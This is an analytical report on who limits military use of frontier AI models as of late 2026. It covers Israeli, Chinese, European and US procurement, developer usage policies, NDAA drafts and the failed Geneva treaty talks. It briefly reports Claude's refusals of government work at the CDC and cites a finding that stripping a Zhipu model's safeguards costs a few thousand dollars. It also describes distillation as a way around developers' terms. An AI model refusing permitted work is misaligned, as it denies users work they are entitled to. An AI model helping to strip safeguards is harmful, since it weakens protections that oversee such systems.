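Amazon was a natural choice because the Israeli military already used it. In early 2024, a military department sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud for a facial recognition project, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, which summarizes a Guardian investigation of November 2026. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. But the department had reportedly notified the company of the upload, so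 Amazon may have known more than its statement suggests.

The cut-off therefore shows that a supplier can enforce a usage limit against a military if the supplier runs the servers and hasn't given up that right in the contract. It is doubtful that the cut-off reduced surveillance. Moving a large archive and rebuilding the tools around it takes time and money, but nobody has published figures on what the move cost the unit or how long its analysts went without the AI services.

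### What the Chinese military asks for

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its purchases online, so outsiders can see some of what it wants. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, and nearly three-quarters of the 338 that won more than once declared no state ownership. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the PLA has embraced prototypes and short purchasing timelines, much as the Pentagon has.

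Language models are a small part of this buying. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents over six months that called for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Taiwan News (2025), citing Reuters, gives a lower count of about a dozen tenders that year. The requests are varied:

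- In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- In August 2025, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison.
- Other notices asked for DeepSeek to help coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

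These examples come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. A notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether it received a working system or used it. Two committees of the US House of Representatives had similarly limited evidence in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

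Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful these models are. Some at the National University of Defense Technology praise DeepSeek for needing less computing power than its American rivals, which would make it easier to run on drones that lose their connection. Others, at an army artillery academy, point out that the R1 model is too large for small drones. V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, reasons less deeply and sometimes produces "over-aggressive target assignments", in Cheung and Lau's summary. Several of these writers recommend that people keep control of such systems. Anthropic made a similar argument about reliability to the Pentagon, but in China the argument comes from the military's own researchers.

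### Could a Chinese developer refuse?

No Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have refused to work with its own military, and the law gives Chinese developers less room to refuse than American companies have. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The government's policy of "military-civil fusion" also encourages the army to draw on private companies. Neither requires companies to bid for every contract, and most sellers probably want the business.

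Chinese companies have set limits for other customers. DJI, the drone maker, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 to keep its products out of combat. That October, Unitree, which makes robot dogs, joined Boston Dynamics and other manufacturers in a public pledge not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. McFaul and Bresnick have nonetheless seen notices in which the Chinese military sought both companies' products. The notices don't prove that either company sold to the military, since a reseller can supply a drone or robot without the manufacturer's agreement.

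AI developers have even less control because the companies that sign the contracts are often integrators. One of the biggest DeepSeek-related contracts went to 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi that builds computing systems on Huawei chips. The army can specify DeepSeek's models and 100 Trust can install them without DeepSeek signing anything.

Some developers may have closer ties. IANS reports that, according to the House committees, members or associates of a Chinese cyber espionage unit visited the Beijing offices of Zhipu, another leading developer, several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not describe what the visitors discussed. The visits alone don't show whether Zhipu accepted them willingly or felt unable to decline.

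### Limits on a model that anyone can download

DeepSeek once had a stricter written rule on military use than any American frontier developer. The license for its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited "military use in any way". A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, a standard open-source license that permits any use. It released an updated V3 on the same terms in March 2025. The ban probably made little practical difference, because DeepSeek would have had to sue China's army to enforce it.

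Like Meta's Llama, V3 and R1 are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer can't see how people use such a model, can't switch it off, and may not know who has it. Of the four possible sources of limits, statutes and military policy still apply to the user. A license applies in theory, but the developer has no contract to terminate and no records that could reveal a breach. The model may still have trained refusals, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from a recent Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

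IANS reported that in May 2026 the Chinese military invited comments on a project that would run Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and MiniMax on an internal network with no internet access. American businesses use such models in the same way. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. Both Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one.

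Developers have more control over closed models, but not complete control. Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese military intelligence was very likely using OpenAI's models as well as Meta's downloadable ones. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that military researchers in China have also used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defense systems. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can give the new model some of the original's abilities without binding it to the original developer's terms. The developer can close the accounts it detects, but can't recall outputs already collected.

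Open-weight models also shorten the time that a limit on a closed model matters. Five months after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level, according to the House committee. Those five months are still useful if defenders use them to repair software, but they are short compared with the years a contract is supposed to last.

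Chips are harder to copy than model weights. In May 2025, a Chinese military laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which US export rules restrict, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that tighter controls on chips would slow both the developers and the army. The notices they cite show demand for the chips but not how many the army obtained, and many require Chinese hardware instead.

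### What is known of the European agreements

European governments talk more about their own control over the technology than about a supplier's right to restrict them. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris-based developer, that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to the company's models. The ministry said the models would run on French infrastructure. It published no usage limits, and Mistral has released many of its models under an open-source license that doesn't restrict how they are used. France could use those models against Mistral's wishes, although it would lose the company's help in adapting them.

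Britain has separate arrangements with several companies. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI describes possible work in areas including defense and security, but it is not legally binding and does not list prohibited uses. Two months later, the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract for a secure cloud isolated from the public internet. The isolation protects British secrets, but it probably also prevents Google from seeing how the ministry uses the cloud.

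Germany's best-known military AI company, Helsing, is in a different position because it makes weapons. German lawmakers approved an order for its attack drones in early 2026. Helsing has said it sells only to democracies, but that policy doesn't limit how buyers use its products. It also says its HX-2 drone keeps a human involved in all critical decisions. The public terms don't make clear whether the software blocks attacks that an operator hasn't approved, which could be a real safeguard, or whether Helsing is only describing how it expects customers to use the drone. Mistral and Helsing have worked together on military AI since February 2025, so neither began with the reluctance to build weapons that American developers once shared.

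### Does restraint in one country only help its rivals?

| Agreement or model | Who may restrict use | Who can see a breach | Has a supplier enforced a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Google and Amazon (Nimbus) | Israel; the contract reportedly bars the companies from doing so | Mainly Israel | No known case |
| Israel: Microsoft | Microsoft, under its standard terms | Microsoft in part, from business records; leaks supplied the rest | Yes, in September 2025 |
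| China: open-weight models | The state and the military | The military | No known case |
| France: Mistral | Terms not public; its open models carry no usage limits | Probably only the ministry, on its own systems | No known case |
| Britain: Google Cloud | Terms not public | Probably only the ministry | No known case |
| Germany: Helsing | Helsing chooses its customers; other terms not public | Not public | No known case |

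American officials and developers often argue that China will gain if American companies hold back. The Israeli case supports part of that argument, because the customer turned to another supplier. But that supplier was Amazon, so Microsoft's restraint benefited another American company. A rule covering every American cloud provider would have prevented the switch to Amazon, though Israel might then have built its own data centers or looked elsewhere.

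The Chinese notices are weak evidence that American limits help China. China's military was asking for Zhipu's models by October 2024, when several American developers were loosening their policies, and it would have wanted Chinese models regardless of what Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed. No public evidence shows that an American usage limit let China field something first.

How much a limit disadvantages a military also depends on what it prohibits. A ban on using AI to monitor Americans gives the Chinese military no obvious advantage in a war. A ban on fully autonomous weapons could give it one if such weapons worked well and only China had them, and the requests for drone coordination show that China is interested. For now, China's own researchers report the kind of unreliability that Anthropic cited, so a military that waited for better models might lose little.

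The argument is much stronger for decisions about who can obtain a model. An American developer can directly improve China's capabilities by publishing its model's weights or failing to stop large-scale distillation, whatever its contract with the US government allows. Refusing to let the Pentagon analyze purchased data, by contrast, leaves China's capabilities unchanged.

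## Who sets the limits at the end of 2026

In December 2026, the executive branch decides most of what the American military may do with a frontier model. Developers still publish rules, but their military contracts override many of them. Congress is considering its first broad rules on AI in weapons. In November, an arms conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations on the subject.

### Company rules and the contracts that override them

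A developer usually has one set of rules for the public and another for its military customers. These are the latest known rules of six developers:

| Developer | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Effect of military terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its military policy bans lethal autonomous warfare | The same policy bans mass surveillance of Americans | Exceptions for some intelligence and cyber work, but not for these two bans; the Pentagon has excluded the company |
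| DeepSeek | No limit; the license permits any use | No limit | Nothing to override |
| Google | No specific ban since February 2025; work must respect international law and human rights | The same | Reportedly "any lawful government purpose", with a statement that both uses "should not" happen without proper oversight |
| Meta | The Llama license bans military use | The license bans espionage | American defense and security agencies and their contractors have been exempt since November 2024 |
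| OpenAI | A general ban on developing or using weapons, and a 2026 red line against directing autonomous ones | A 2026 red line against mass domestic surveillance | "All lawful purposes"; the weapons ban applies only where law or policy already requires human control, and the surveillance ban only to intentional use |
| xAI | No limit reported | No limit reported | Reportedly "all lawful use" |

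The gap is widest at OpenAI, whose usage policy forbids ordinary customers to develop or use weapons while its Pentagon contract permits anything lawful. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, since an army, unlike an anonymous user, answers to a government. Even so, OpenAI's strictest rule on weapons no longer covers the Pentagon, the customer with the most weapons.

Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons among the permitted uses, as Tillipman notes. Any such limit stopped applying on the classified networks once the Pentagon removed Claude. A usage limit in one supplier's contract covers only that supplier's product, so a buyer can escape the limit by changing suppliers.

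The January memorandum gave officials until July 8 to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract. If they met that deadline, a developer's public policy now has no effect on the Pentagon unless the developer negotiates an exception.

### What Congress passed for 2026

Congress sets defense policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. The president signed the 2026 act on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The act's AI sections deal mostly with security and planning. According to Lawfare, one orders a department-wide policy on protecting AI models from cyberattack, and another orders security standards that all relevant procurement contracts will require.

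The act also creates a committee of senior Pentagon leaders to study progress toward artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the committee as necessary preparation for future risks. LawAI is less confident because the act provides no dedicated staff or budget, and the committee's busy members may hand the work to subordinates with less authority.

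Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, expected the act to affect US use of AI in war and intelligence for decades. But the act largely left department policy and contracts to govern the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over.

### The Senate committee's rules for weapons

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that goes much further. It is mostly based on a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under the draft, an autonomous weapon would have to:

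- let people supervise it, intervene and stop it, with a way back to manual control if something fails;
- give its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The draft would also write Directive 3000.09's review process into statute, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting its own policy. It would create a database of failures and near misses and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee wasn't trying to keep autonomous weapons out of the armed forces, and in the draft it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

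Small Wars Journal reports that the committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The journal probably overstates the effect of an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly when it says the amendment would block the removal of people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never required a person to approve each attack.

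The draft could still strengthen OpenAI's contract, because the contract's weapons ban depends on what law or policy requires. If the draft became law, OpenAI could argue that requiring supervision and a manual override amounts to requiring human control. The Pentagon could answer that supervising a weapon is different from controlling what it attacks.

The draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This is broader than the language OpenAI obtained in March, because "individuals" includes people on temporary visas and "profile" could cover a single search of purchased records that names nobody in advance. Liang still finds the draft less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Such a short, broad ban leaves the Pentagon's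 lawyers to decide what counts as profiling. Taken literally, the ban might also stop a military base from using AI to screen its visitors.

Much would depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check that these weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### What the other bills would add

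The Coons-Reed bill was one of six Senate proposals on military AI in 2026. The table draws on a comparison in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), on the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office, and on NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

| Bill and sponsors | Main approach | A notable requirement |
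|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons, Reed) | Certification and testing of autonomous weapons | Sort AI systems by how much human judgment they need to reduce risks to life |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | A clear chain of command for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Test with a realistic civilian presence, whatever type of agreement the Pentagon buys under |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | A ban on three uses, including nuclear launch | Show that systems that use force make no more errors than trained people |
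| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | A ban on nuclear launch by AI, domestic surveillance of Americans and most fully autonomous weapons | Send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for further review |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Design and testing rules that preserve human control | Train operators to work with the machine in realistic conditions |
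| WARP Act (Kelly, Cotton) | A study of how AI affects military staff | Find out where AI improves people's performance and where it weakens it |

The committee also took substantial parts of Kelly's bill and included the WARP Act. It left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

Schiff's testing rule matters for frontier models because the Pentagon has bought them mainly through prototype agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Slotkin's error standard would be hard to meet. Maven's computer vision would have failed it in the published tests, where human analysts were more accurate.

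Just Security finds that nearly all the proposals rely on human judgment as the main safeguard, but none comprehensively defines meaningful human control or settles how much time and information an operator needs.

The House version of the 2027 act is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update Directive 3000.09 itself. But the new directive would have to cover mission planning, which the current one does not, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In that respect, the House version comes closer to how the military uses frontier models. Clark, who directs a defense center at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the Pentagon had used a lot of mission-planning software for strikes on Iran and that "you now need to have some kind of governance around those too".

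Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees the House and Senate versions of the bill as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Both chambers released new versions on December 8, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that they still differ.

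The House's December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has no general rules for autonomous weapons in its title on research and testing. This leaves open whether the Senate committee's rules will survive, because Congress put most of the 2026 act's AI provisions in a different title.

### A similar clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed its own version of the "any lawful use" clause. As Tillipman described the draft in March, an AI system could not refuse to produce data or analysis because of "the Contractor’s or Service Provider’s discretionary policies". It's unclear whether GSA has since adopted it.

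The draft addresses refusals more directly than Hegseth's January memorandum, which only told the Pentagon to use models free of such constraints. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed that the government has a fair reason for wanting this. Refusals that the law requires would presumably remain, because a company has no discretion over them.

But a limit on domestic surveillance may matter even more in civilian agencies, which hold tax, health and immigration records on US residents. The draft clause would also reopen Anthropic's dispute with the government. Judge Lin's August ruling lets civilian agencies keep buying Claude, and the clause would require them to ask Anthropic for roughly what it refused the Pentagon in February.

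### How the Geneva talks ended

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. They began a review conference in Geneva on November 16, and by midweek 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

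A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over the last two days:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
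- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

An expert group will keep working on the document until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). There was no treaty to sign, but all the parties accepted the final wording, including those that had wanted much more.

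Løvold, who clearly favors a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, as does JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). His evidence against Russia is more specific than his evidence against the United States. He reports that Russia's delegates said they had no instructions to accept any negotiations and objected to particular words on the last night. He says only in general terms that the United States helped weaken the text.

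Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the convention, as governments did to ban antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either ban. If the United States stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the treaty would not change what "lawful" means in a Pentagon contract.

Governments have also endorsed voluntary principles, including a political declaration on military AI and two documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Goussac and Boulanin argue that such commitments should affect what armies buy, but found it hard to determine how the states they studied apply them in procurement.

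### Should contracts make the rules?

Tillipman calls the American system "regulation by contract" and thinks it is badly suited to surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence. A contract binds only its parties, who can change it whenever they agree to, and usually nobody else can read it. She says OpenAI and the Pentagon revised their surveillance terms in March because of a public backlash, not a formal legal review, and that the public learned of the new wording from Altman's social media posts.

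Her other objection is about remedies. In an ordinary federal contract they usually come too late, and under a prototype agreement a supplier has only the ones it negotiated. The supplier may not even be able to leave. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. The administration is also cutting back the standard procurement rules, which leaves more to what each company can negotiate.

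Goussac and Boulanin are more hopeful about procurement, but only if it is "deliberately structured" for the purpose. They want governments to write testable requirements before inviting bids, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test methods. They also want governments to publish what they expect, so that suppliers can design for it from the start, and to keep enough expertise to test suppliers' claims themselves. They accept that this is hard, because officials often lack technical knowledge, companies guard commercial secrets, and the models keep changing.

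These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Tillipman objects to limits that one company negotiates in private, while Goussac and Boulanin want public requirements for every supplier. A published standard clause would address much of her objection. Hegseth's January order shows how quickly an official can try to impose such a clause. He used that power to remove suppliers' conditions, but a later secretary could use it to require independent tests.

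Requirements of this kind restrict the supplier, though, and Anthropic wanted limits on the government as buyer. A government that doesn't want limits on its own surveillance is unlikely to write them into its standard contract, which is the best reason to turn to Congress. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues for a statute because the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time without a vote. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) also calls for rules in the 2027 act. Emil Michael argued in February that elected officials, not companies, should decide. His argument supports legislation too, although he thought existing law was enough.

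The usual argument for setting limits by contract is that Congress is too slow. OpenAI obtained its contract language on purchased data three days after signing, while the Senate committee did not propose a ban until June and Congress still had not enacted one in early December. A developer that thinks its model is too unreliable for a weapon can't wait for a statute, because it has to decide now what to sell, and the contract is the only legal tool it controls.

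This is a good argument for keeping contractual limits until Congress acts, but a weaker one for relying on them permanently. Congress passes a defense act every year, so it can regularly set rules. It can also apply them through contracts, as it did in the 2026 act with security standards that suppliers must meet.

The spread of "any lawful use" clauses makes legislation more powerful than it was. These clauses let the Pentagon use a developer's AI for anything the law allows, so a new prohibition would immediately narrow what every such contract permits, including contracts outsiders have never seen. No developer would have to reopen negotiations, and none could win business by offering looser terms. But the prohibition would need clear wording. If Congress only moves "appropriate levels of human judgment" from a directive into a statute, the Pentagon will still decide in most cases what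 is appropriate. The Senate draft's requirement to keep records of how a weapon selected its targets is clearer, because an inspector can check whether the records exist.

### How much restraint the industry ever shared

Each AI developer wrote its own policy on military use, so the industry never had common wording for its limits. Even now, there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons," according to Just Security. The claim that military deals wore down the industry's shared limits assumes that such limits existed.

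The companies' wording is more alike in 2026 than it was before, though they now promise less. Anthropic's military policy, OpenAI's contract and, reportedly, Google's contract all mention both autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but only Anthropic's policy prohibits both without conditions.

The leading developers of language models agreed more in practice, and until 2024 they mostly stayed away from weapons work. This reluctance has weakened the most, and by 2026 the military was using frontier models in its targeting software. There is still no public evidence that a frontier model has run a fully autonomous weapon, but the models' unreliability may explain that as well as any company's restraint.

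No enforceable rule ever covered the whole industry. The closest thing to one was a company's power to enforce its own terms, as Microsoft did against an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. American developers have since lost some of that power through Google's reported concession on filters and the president's June memorandum.

Altman doesn't seem to have believed in a shared limit by March 2026. Tillipman quotes him telling OpenAI's staff that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want."
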